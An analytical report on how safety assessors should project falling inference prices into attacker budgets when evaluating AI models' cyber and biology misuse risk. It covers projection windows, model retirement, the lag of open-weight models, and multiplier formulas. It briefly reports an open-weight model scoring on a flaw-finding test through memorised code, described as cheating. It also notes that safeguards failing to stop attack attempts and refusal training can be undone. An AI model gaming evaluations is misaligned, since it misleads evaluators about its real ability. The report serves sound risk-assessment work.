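A fall in the fixed-capability price does not necessarily give an attacker proportionally more tokens from the model under assessment. If matching that model's score costs a tenth as much after a year, the attacker may still not be able to buy ten times as many of its tokens.

METR's July 2026 note on measuring ability shows what would have to be true. Let s_old(x) be the old model's score after spending x dollars, and s_new(x) the new one's. The shortcut works if there is a single number k such that

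s_new(x) = s_old(kx)

for every x. A dollar spent on the new model would then do as much as k dollars spent on the old one, at every level of difficulty. METR sees some reason to doubt this, because new models seem to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expenditure.

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. On the hacking exercises, they improved in all three ways, so needing fewer tokens was only part of the improvement.

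Suppose an old model levels off at a 20% chance of completing a harmful project once the attacker has spent $1,000. A new model reaches 20% for $10 and 60% for $1,000. The price of a 20% chance has fallen 100-fold, but an attacker who got 100 times as many tokens of the old model would still have a 20% chance. An assessor using the shortcut would exaggerate the old model's future risk by assuming that its curve kept rising. The assessor would also miss the new model's 60% chance at $1,000, the figure that matters to a security team.

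The same caution applies to Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of falling costs, which is based on successively cheaper models. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, fell at a median of 73-fold a year. The estimate is also unstable. A weighted average across score levels gives 32,000-fold a year, mostly because OpenAI's very expensive o1 distorts the trend at one level. Without that level, the average is 27-fold.

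Using more tokens can make up for a weaker model, within limits. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, weaker models needed 1.6 million tokens, 14 times the 111,000 needed by models trained with about ten times as much computing. But extra tokens are a poorer substitute for a stronger model on hard problems. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released together and found that the larger one gained about five times as much from extra tokens on a scientific programming benchmark.

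Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* sketches curves in which a model's costs at first grow roughly in line with the size of the task, as a person's wages would. Past some size, the model needs far more tokens for each further gain. A better model is somewhat cheaper throughout and reaches that point at a larger task size. Redwood Research drew the curves from invented data, so they show a hypothesized pattern, not a measured one.

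In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of code-breaking, Claude Mythos 5 broke 61 different algorithms with two hours per task and 75 with sixteen, many of them in weakened versions. The paper attributes the gain to more time for building and running attacks, not to new skill in code-breaking. The gain is still serious for an attacker whose target is one of the additional 14. Of the algorithms that remained unbroken, some had sound attacks that needed more computing than even sixteen hours allowed, and others had no practical attack that a larger budget could have run.

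AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. An attacker with one target may therefore have reason to go back to an older model, in which case a cut in its price would matter even after a stronger model had come out.

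## How long the projection should run

The length of the projection determines how much of the future fall in prices an assessment counts. If the price of running a model falls by two-thirds each year, the same budget buys three times as many tokens after one year and 27 times as many after three. The assessor needs to justify the end date, which depends largely on whether anyone can still withdraw the model or change its safeguards.

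### Five end points

The window could end at any of these points:

1. The next scheduled assessment, when someone tests the model again at the prices of the day.
2. The model's retirement, when its provider stops selling it.
3. The release of an equally capable open-weight model, after which the assessed model adds little to what attackers can already do.
4. The time by which defenders have adapted, so that the capability no longer does serious harm.
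5. No end at all, in which case the assessor counts price declines for as long as anyone could run the model.

The table applies each one to a closed model, an open-weight model, and a closed model whose weights (its parameters) a thief has copied.

| End point | Closed model | Open-weight model | Stolen closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next assessment | Suitable if the provider can act on the result | Too early, because nobody can recall the copies | Too early for the stolen copy |
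| Retirement | The latest sensible end | No such date exists | Ends sales but not use of the copy |
| Equal open-weight model | Often the earliest end | Suitable only if the other model is already out | Suitable, because the theft then adds little |
| Defenders have adapted | Seldom needed | Suitable if someone can date it | Harder to date, because defenders may not know of the theft |
| No end | Too long | The cautious choice | The cautious choice |

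*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves of model weights. The provider can't disable a stolen copy by closing accounts or retiring the model. The window for that copy starts on the day of the theft. If an equal open-weight model appears six months after release, a theft one month after release gives the thief five months with a capability that most attackers lack, while a theft in the tenth month adds almost nothing. Treating theft as a separate case with its own probability is clearer than extending the window for ordinary customers to cover it.

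### How long providers keep a model on sale

Unless someone steals a closed model, the window can't sensibly extend past the model's retirement. The table gives six model lifetimes, calculated from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the equivalent pages from OpenAI and Google Cloud, and the launch date in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). For Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4, the lifetime starts on the date in the snapshot's name, which may be slightly before release.

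| Model | Start | Retirement | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | Not before 16 October 2026 | At least 16 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
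| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | 40 months |

The longest lifetime is about nine times the shortest. GPT-4.5 was a research preview, though, and OpenAI warns that it may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. Most of the main models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched in 2025 have been, or will be, on sale for 12 to 21 months.

An assessor usually doesn't know at release when a model will be retired. Anthropic gives an earliest retirement date and at least 60 days' notice of the actual date. For Claude Fable 5.2, the earliest date is a year after its launch in November 2026. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. About 18 months is therefore a reasonable guess at the window for a new closed model, if nothing else ends it sooner. A provider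 that wanted its assessors to use a shorter window could commit at release to a fixed retirement date.

Some access can continue after that date. Amazon's Bedrock service and the version of Claude that Google manages set their own retirement schedules, so the relevant date is the last one on any platform. OpenAI sometimes lets developers buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to go through its sales team, which would deter many attackers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models, and the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. If it did, the old assessment would need a new projection period. A thief could also copy the preserved weights.

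An open-weight model has no retirement date because no company controls all the copies. A host can stop offering it, but anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can keep running it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Users can often also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

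Hardware limits who can run the largest open models. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running them with one widely used serving program requires at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, considers such a model open but says most people who have a copy can't run it. However, an attacker can rent the machines, and as hardware gets cheaper, more of the people who kept a copy will be able to use it. The number of possible users could therefore still be growing years after release.

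### When an open-weight model catches up

The projection window for a closed model may need to end long before the model is retired. In its July 2026 study, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

In AISI's tests on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The two models still matched when AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks. On simulated network attacks, with up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network attack comparison weaker evidence because it rests on far fewer tests.

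Suppose an assessor plans an 18-month projection for a new closed model, and an equally capable open-weight model arrives after 4 to 7 months. An attacker who can't afford the closed model can then use the open one, so price cuts in the last 11 to 14 months add little to the closed model's marginal risk. Closed models' list prices often stay flat for longer than 4 to 7 months, so there may be no price cut before the open-weight model arrives.

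Attackers may save more by switching models than from any such price cut. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost per task of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These savings matter for forecasting attacks, but like the savings from other cheaper successors, they belong mainly in the newer model's assessment.

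Most other estimates of the lag are similar. Lyptus Research put it at 5.7 months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro was longer, at about eight months. AISI had found a lag of only five months for the same model on its short cyber tasks. But in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. This suggests a lag of more than seven months on that test. The two agencies' findings are therefore closer than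 their headline figures, and an assessor concerned with long attacks should use the longer lag.

#### Whether the lag will hold for a new model

AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A closed model far ahead of the previous trend could stay unmatched for more than 7 months.

Later tests give some idea of how that jump is spreading. In a joint evaluation in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The agencies also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working exploits. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks, while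 the leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the next month. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark. Mythos Preview had done so in 56. On this task, an open-weight model had almost caught up with one of April's two leading models in about four months.

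GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Irregular tested it on 13 multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

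Models with equal scores may still differ in ability. In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Memorised code is less useful against private software. Irregular had also seen this behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily inflate the open model's score relative to theirs.

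The lag can also mislead because researchers usually measure it backward, from an open-weight model to the first closed model with the same score. An assessor has to measure forward, from a closed model to the first open-weight model that matches it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5, counting from Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026 to the release of Ergo's weights on 1 December. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5's score by 4 November, so an assessor of Fable 5 should have ended the window after 148 days at most.

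The average time open-weight models take to match leading models excludes any they haven't matched yet. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, well above the 337 of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody yet knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368. If the unmatched models turn out to be unusually hard to match, the average will be too short to use for projections.

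A window of about seven months is a sensible starting point for a closed model's cyber capabilities, with a longer one if the model is far above the trend. AISI cautions against applying its result to other fields, so for biology the assessor should end the projection at the model's expected retirement date until somebody has measured the lag in that field.

This end point works badly for an open-weight model. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 within about two months, and counting only marginal risk would have ended GLM-5.2's window at that point. But when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it could not know that Moonshot would release Kimi K3. If every developer relied on the next one's release, each would assess a window of only a few weeks, even though their models would be available for years.

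### Whether defenders keep up

Attackers are not the only people who benefit from cheaper AI. Pilz and colleagues modelled how AI capabilities spread as training becomes cheaper. They write a model's performance as

p = f(i)

where i is the money a developer spends on computing for training, and f describes how well that money turns into performance. Better chips and algorithms raise f over time. This has an access effect, in which reaching a given performance takes less money, and a performance effect, in which the same money buys better performance. As an example of the access effect, they cite a standard image-recognition result that cost over $1,000 in training in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

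Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million now and the cost falls tenfold each year. The largest developers have such a model now, a company with $10 million can train one in a year, and a group with $1 million can train one in two years. By then, the largest developers can train a much better model for $100 million. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and could use their better models to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Even if the models stopped improving, the largest developers could run many more copies for defence.

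The time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors has been called the critical period, because society can use it to prepare. AISI also treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. A lag of 4 to 7 months therefore shortens the projection for a closed model, but it also gives defenders less time before the capability is available without safeguards.

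Defenders have access to strong models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company began offering approved defenders two levels of access in August 2026, under the name Daybreak. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating flaws and checking that fixes work. AISI's *Blog* describes work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers.

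Whether falling prices favour the defender depends on how many users install the fixes. Suppose each run of a model has an independent 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. The attacker can afford 10 runs, while the software's maker can afford 100 and finishes its runs first. The attacker has an 18% chance of finding the flaw, but the maker has an 87% chance of finding it and issuing a fix. If every user installs the fix at once, the attacker's chance of success is about 2%. If the price of a run then falls to a fifth, the attacker can afford 50 runs and the maker 500. The maker almost certainly finds the flaw, and the attacker's chance of success falls to nearly zero.

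The result changes if half the users never install the fix. The attacker's chance against a randomly chosen user then rises from about 10% before the price cut to 32% after it. The attacker is now much more likely to find the flaw, and although the maker is also better at finding it, that doesn't protect users who don't update.

Pilz and colleagues recognise that defence could fall behind for other reasons. A defensive system may need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which brings new risks and may require changes to the rules. Developers may not build such systems unless governments pay for them. Some fields may also favour the attacker however capable the defender's model is. In biology, even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

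For that reason, they also suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These controls can work even when the knowledge is widely available, but they won't be introduced just because tokens get cheaper.

A projection can reasonably end when defenders have adapted to a specific, measurable weakness. If a model's main danger was its ability to exploit one set of flaws, the projection could end when nearly all the affected machines had been patched. A general ability to find new flaws may never have such an end date, because developers keep writing new software and some organisations update years later than others. An assessor who assumes that all defenders will be ready within a year is likely to be wrong about the hospitals and small firms that are the easiest targets.

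### Retesting as prices fall

For many closed models, the next scheduled assessment is the earliest of the end points, and some would say it makes projection unnecessary. A retest uses the price attackers pay at the time, so assessors don't have to choose between assuming a 2-fold and a 30-fold annual decline. It can also use better agent software than existed at release. If the result is worse than expected, the provider can strengthen its monitoring, restrict the riskiest uses to approved customers or withdraw the model.

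The provider of a closed model usually decides when its price falls, so it can test the model at the new price before announcing a cut. Testing every six months would have been too late for the sharp cut to GPT-5.6 Luna's price, which came three weeks after launch.

A retest need not cost much. If testers recorded the model's capability curve up to five times the tokens the attacker could afford at release, they can read the effect of a fivefold price cut from the existing curve. They need further runs only if the price falls further or they have reason to think a better set-up would raise the whole curve.

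The case for projecting anyway is that retests may not happen, or may come too late. A price cut alone would not trigger a retest under Google DeepMind's framework, for example, and testers may be too busy assessing new models. A provider may also be more reluctant to restrict a product once customers have built their businesses on it than before release, when it would only have to change its own plans.

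An assessor can allow for falling prices with a short projection that covers the time until somebody can act on a retest. If tests happen every six months, each test takes a month, and adding new safeguards takes another month, the projection should run for eight months. It could be much shorter for a provider that promises to test before every price cut. If the provider has not committed to retesting, the projection should run until an equally capable open-weight model is likely to appear or the provider retires its own model, whichever comes first.

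After a developer publishes a model's weights, retesting can warn defenders but can't take the model away from attackers. The decision to publish is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse, so the assessment for that decision has to cover later inference prices.

Developers can postpone the decision to publish a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI jointly reported, among other findings, that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. In principle, that left Moonshot four days to reconsider while it still controlled access. A gap of several months would allow fuller testing and let defenders use the model first. Pilz and colleagues go further and recommend giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers.

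A developer can also try to build in safeguards that remain after release. AISI tested one such method, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, on open-weight protein models. The method was effective and selective, but a user might undo it with further training. An assessor should therefore test the model both as released and after a reasonable attempt to restore the missing ability.

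### Projecting without an end date

If the price keeps falling and the projection window never ends, the budget multiplier grows without limit. No assessor can test a model with an infinite budget, but that may not be necessary. If the model's success rate levels off at 100 million tokens, the assessor can use that rate and ignore later price cuts.

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget the testers can afford, they could report the results at 1, 10 and 100 times the attacker's release-day budget and estimate when the attacker could afford each level of use. If prices fall threefold each year, the attacker could afford ten times as many tokens after about two years and 100 times as many after about four. The developer would then have to decide whether to still publish the weights, knowing what an attacker could do with them in four years. If the result at 100 times the budget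 is unacceptable, a slower fall in prices would only delay the problem.

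## Calculating the larger budget

Once an assessor has chosen an attacker budget, a price, a rate of decline and a window, the number of tokens follows from one formula. Suppose the model costs P₀ dollars per million tokens at release and the price is divided by g each year. After t years the price is P₀ / g^t, so an attacker with B dollars can afford

N(t) = (B / P₀) × g^t

million tokens. B / P₀ is what the budget buys on release day, and g^t is the budget multiplier. With B = $1,000, P₀ = $5 and g = 3, the attacker can afford 200 million tokens at release, 600 million after one year and 1.8 billion after two.

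These are tokens of the assessed model only if g describes that model's own price, not the price of matching its score.

P₀ should be the average price the attacker pays. For an agent this can be far below the list price, because much of what it reads is earlier text billed at a discount. At $5 per million tokens, 50 million tokens would cost $250, yet AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit averaged about $10. Some of those runs probably ended early, and discounted rereading may explain much of the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues point out that including or excluding reread tokens moves a capability curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. The multiplier is therefore the same in both cases, but the assessor has to count tokens the same way in the price and in the curve.

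### When the attacker spends the money

The multiplier for a window of L years depends on when in the window the attacker buys the tokens.

For an attack on the last day, the multiplier is g^L. This value is suitable for modelling a patient attacker, or for a developer who wants to know the most the budget could buy before the window closes.

An attacker who spends evenly throughout the window spends B / L a year. Adding up the tokens bought at each moment gives

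(B / P₀) × (1 / L) × ∫₀ᴸ g^t dt = (B / P₀) × (g^L − 1) / (L ln g)

so the multiplier is (g^L − 1) / (L ln g), where ln is the natural logarithm. The same expression gives the average multiplier for an attacker who spends everything on one day, if that day is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window.

The multiplier for an attack halfway through the window is g^(L/2). This is also the median multiplier for an attack on a random day, since half the possible dates give the attacker more tokens and half give fewer.

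The table shows the three multipliers for a two-year window.

| Annual decline factor (g) | Attack at the end | Even spending | Attack at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (better hardware alone) | 1.69 | 1.31 | 1.3 |
| 3 (early price falls at open-weight hosts) | 9 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 5 (low end for a fixed capability) | 25 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 10 (high end for a fixed capability) | 100 | 21.5 | 10 |

At g = 1.3, the timing of the spending hardly matters. At g = 10, an attacker who waits until the end of the window to spend gets ten times as many tokens as one who spends at the midpoint, and an attacker who spends evenly buys about 69% of the tokens in the last six months. The length of the window matters at least as much. For the eight-month window that suits a provider who retests every six months, the end-of-window multipliers are only about 1.2, 2.1, 2.9 and 4.6.

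Estimates of the hardware rate differ. An older one from Epoch AI, which included each chip's share of its server's cost and adjusted for inflation, found that performance per dollar improves around 30% a year, so g = 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues used that estimate as a 30% annual fall in cost, which is a slightly faster decline, with g = 1.43. A newer Epoch AI series covers the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025 and gives an improvement of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Over two years, the three figures give multipliers of 1.7, 2.0 and 2.2. The newer series uses the chips' rated peak performance, so the gain on a real model could be larger or smaller.

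### From tokens to successful attacks

Suppose an attacker with $1,000 has 100 targets and makes one $10 attempt on each. At $5 per million, each attempt gets 2 million tokens. If the success rate of AISI's hypothetical model rises steadily from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, the 25 points are spread over 4.64 doublings, or about 5.4 points each:

s = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(m)

Here, s is the success rate in per cent and m is the budget multiplier. The next table uses the multipliers for an attack at the end of two years. Its last column gives the cost of the same number of tokens on release day.

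| g | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt at release prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.4 million | 9% | $17 |
| 3 | 18 million | 22% | $90 |
| 5 | 50 million | 30% | $250 |
| 10 | 200 million | 41% | $1,000 |

On release day the attacker could expect to break into about five of the 100 targets. Two years later the same $1,000 would be enough for about nine if hardware alone improved, and about 41 if prices fell tenfold a year.

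On a curve like this, an exponential fall in price raises the success rate by the same number of points each year. Replacing m with g^t gives s = 5 + 5.4 × t × log₂(g), so the yearly rise is about 2 points at g = 1.3, 12.5 at g = 5 and 18 at g = 10. The success rate is therefore less sensitive to g than the multiplier is. An assessor who uses g = 10 when the true value is 5 overstates the two-year multiplier by a factor of four, but the success rate by only 11 points.

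The curve is an illustration and does not hold for very small or very large budgets. Below about 1 million tokens, it gives a negative success rate. It reaches 100% at roughly 410 billion tokens, which the attacker could afford in a little over five years at g = 10, but no real curve would stay straight that far. The 200 million tokens in the last row are already four times the largest budget on which the illustration is based. The agents that Liu and colleagues ran to 100 million tokens were by then doing worse than fresh starts would have done, so 41% may be too high for a single long attempt.

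Some curves may be nearly flat from the start. Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on a defensive security benchmark with caps of $2.10 and $4.20 per attempt. The higher cap added 0.9 percentage points. But the 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so this result doesn't rule out the gain of 5.4 points per doubling used here.

### When the rate is uncertain

Suppose an assessor thinks that g is equally likely to be 1.3 or 10. The two-year multiplier is then either 1.69 or 100. The mean of these two multipliers is about 51, and their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 13. Averaging the two rates first and then squaring the result would give 32.

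On the illustrative curve, the geometric mean gives the correct expected success rate. The attacker succeeds 9% of the time at the low rate and 41% at the high one, an average of 25%. The curve also gives 25% at the geometric mean multiplier of 13, but about 36% at the arithmetic mean of 51, which is too high. The geometric mean matches because it averages the logarithms of the token counts, and success on this curve rises linearly with the logarithm of tokens.

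It no longer works if harm rises faster than the success rate. METR (2026) notes that a five-point gain in reliability can be worth far more near 100% than in the middle of the range. Suppose an attack has three separate steps, each with the success rate on the illustrative curve. The chance of completing all three is under 0.1% at the low rate of decline and 6.8% at the high one, an average of 3.4%. That average lies between the 1.5% that the geometric mean multiplier would give and the 4.5% that the arithmetic mean would give.

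Testing at either mean can miss a sudden jump. If an attack becomes possible only with 60 times the release-day tokens, the attacker has an even chance of being able to carry it out within two years, but an assessor who tested at 13 or 51 times would find that it couldn't be done.

A cautious assessor should therefore calculate the result for each plausible value of g and average those results, rather than average the multipliers. To judge whether the model could cross a danger threshold, the assessor should test at the high value, because a 50% chance of crossing is already a serious risk. An assessor who has to report a single multiplier should prefer the arithmetic mean, which is never lower than the geometric mean.

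One drawback of the arithmetic mean is that it grows as the evidence gets weaker. Gundlach and colleagues put the annual factor g at 5.3 on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), which becomes 28 over two years (6 to 133). On SWE-bench Verified, they put it at 4.7 (0.7 to 32), which becomes 22 (0.5 to over 1,000). If the uncertainty in the logarithm of g follows a bell curve, the mean two-year multipliers are about 44 for GPQA Diamond and 340 for SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure is almost eight times larger, despite its lower central rate, only because the evidence for it is weaker.

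An assessor can limit this effect by excluding rates of decline faster than the model's own price could fall. Based on the breakdown of past declines, the price of an unchanged open-weight model could fall by a factor of at most about 4.6 a year, or 21 over two years.

### Prices that fall in steps

The formula assumes the price falls a little every day, but the list price of a closed model usually stays the same for the model's whole life or falls once by a large amount. For such a model, the assessor can replace g^t with P₀ / P(t), where P(t) is the actual or assumed price on each date.

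Suppose a provider makes one fivefold price cut during a two-year window. The end-of-window multiplier is 5 whenever the cut comes. For an attacker who spends evenly over the window, the multiplier is 4.9 if the cut comes three weeks after release, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna, but 2 if it comes after 18 months. A smooth decline to the same final price, with g = 2.24, would give 2.5. Under that decline, the multiplier three weeks after release would be only 1.05, when the attacker might already have five times as many tokens. For a closed model, it is simpler to leave g out and test at five times the release-day tokens from the start.

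Hardware also improves unevenly. In Epoch AI's newer series, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An assessor who projected the earlier rate from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 would have expected a multiplier of 1.09, whereas the later rate gives about 2.8.

### Where the multiplier stops mattering

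If a model's success rate levels off at x* tokens per attempt, assessors don't need to test longer attempts. In the illustration, an attempt gets 2 million tokens on release day. If the success rate levelled off at 20 million tokens, only the first tenfold increase would raise it, and it would be about 23% at both g = 5 and g = 10.

McFadyen and colleagues give a formula for the slope that they use to decide whether a curve is level. With h for the slope, it is

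h = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

where y(cap) is the success rate at the cap and y(cap/2) the rate at half of it. The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If it stayed the same beyond the cap, the gain over the window would be h × L × log₁₀(g). At g = 10, a curve just under their one-point limit for a level curve would gain almost 2 points in two years. The illustrative curve, with a slope of about 18, gains 36.

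The way failed runs end also hints at whether a larger budget would help. In the same study, the testers' software stopped a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 31% of runs ended that way and 0.3% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench without feedback, 34.5% ran out of tokens. A larger budget might have helped the runs that ran out of tokens, but it would have done little for a model that kept repeating itself unless someone also changed the set-up.

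An attacker can still spend tokens beyond x* on more attempts. At g = 10, the attacker in the example could make ten attempts of 20 million tokens on each target after two years. If each attempt had an independent 23% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time, though attempts by the same model are seldom independent. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that METR quotes, found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase in attempts. When no automatic check could identify the right answer, common methods of choosing one stopped improving after several hundred attempts. The assessor should therefore limit the number of attempts separately, with a much lower limit for laboratory advice than for software exploits.

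### Buying tomorrow's tokens at today's price

To test what an attacker could do at the end of the window, testers must buy N(L) million tokens at the release-day price. That costs

P₀ × (B / P₀) × g^L = B × g^L

The test costs the attacker's budget times the multiplier, because the release price cancels out. With a two-year horizon, simulating one campaign by an attacker with $1,000 costs $25,000 at g = 5 and $100,000 at g = 10.

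A full evaluation is much larger than one campaign. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes one with 107 tasks, five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. Testing one model in one configuration would therefore take 535 runs, which would cost about $5,350 at AISI's average of $10 a run. The cost would rise to about $134,000 with 25 times the tokens per run, and to about $535,000 with 100 times.

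Using more tokens also takes more time. If a run takes eight hours, one that uses 100 times as many tokens at the same speed takes about 33 days. Brown argues that the only way to be sure what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. Few testers have that long before a release. Axios reported in July 2026 that sharply rising computing costs were putting pressure on the people who test frontier models, and some testers said they were getting far less time with models than before.

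Testers can reduce the cost by continuing the runs that failed at the smaller budget instead of restarting them, and by using the largest budgets only on the tasks closest to serious harm. Shortening the window saves even more. With g = 10, an eight-month window reduces the cost of simulating the $1,000 attacker from $100,000 to about $4,600.

### Extrapolating from cheaper runs

Brown proposes that safety evaluations project test-time compute, which would avoid this cost. Testers run the model at budgets they can afford, fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate the success rate at a budget they can't afford. In the illustration, they would measure success at 2, 10 and 50 million tokens and extend the curve to 200 million. At $5 per million tokens, an attempt capped at 50 million costs at most $250, a quarter of the price of the full test, and the same run can provide the results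 at the smaller budgets.

Extrapolation has worked over very large ranges in some cases. METR quotes results for AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, which solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. A straight line through the first two results, with the number of tries on a logarithmic scale, predicts the third quite well.

The predicted success rate depends on the type of curve. With the budget on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through success rates of 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million gives 41% at 200 million. A logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities, gives 51% when fitted to the same two points. A power law, in which each doubling of the budget multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor, gives 65%. Results at more budgets would help testers choose between the curves, but they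 would need many runs where success rates are low.

A more serious weakness is that averages can hide sudden jumps on individual tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model needs to succeed at any one task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale, so the curve for that task is a steep S.

Suppose the odds of success on one task are (x / 60)³, where x is the budget in millions of tokens. The success rate is about 0.5% at 10 million tokens, 37% at 50 million, 82% at 100 million and 97% at 200 million. A tester who made 20 attempts with 10 million tokens each would have a 91% chance of seeing no successes. Any line fitted to those zeros predicts zero at every budget. If the price per token then fell tenfold, an attacker spending the same amount of money could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and the chance of success on this task would rise from about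 0.5% to 82%.

Cheap runs can still be informative. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, could already distinguish successive generations of AI models. But telling which of two models is better is easier than predicting what one of them will do with 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues also found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would be able to complete. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but still lists how to do this as an open question.

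Testers can use the time a task takes a person to estimate roughly the budget at which a jump might come. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared that time with the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed. The tokens rose roughly in proportion to the time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. AISI's 20-hour network attack needed at least 30 million tokens, so a similar 40-hour attack might need at least 49 to 60 million. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and the trend covers only tasks that some model has solved. Testers can therefore use it to show that a budget was probably too small, but not that a larger one would be enough.

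A tester can also check the method against existing results. Kassianik and colleagues consider claims about larger budgets most credible when they compare completed runs with the same runs cut off at a lower limit. A tester could take runs that went to 50 million tokens, hide everything after 10 million, forecast the results at 50 million and compare the forecast with the actual results. If the method misses late successes at 50 million, it will probably miss them at 200 million too.

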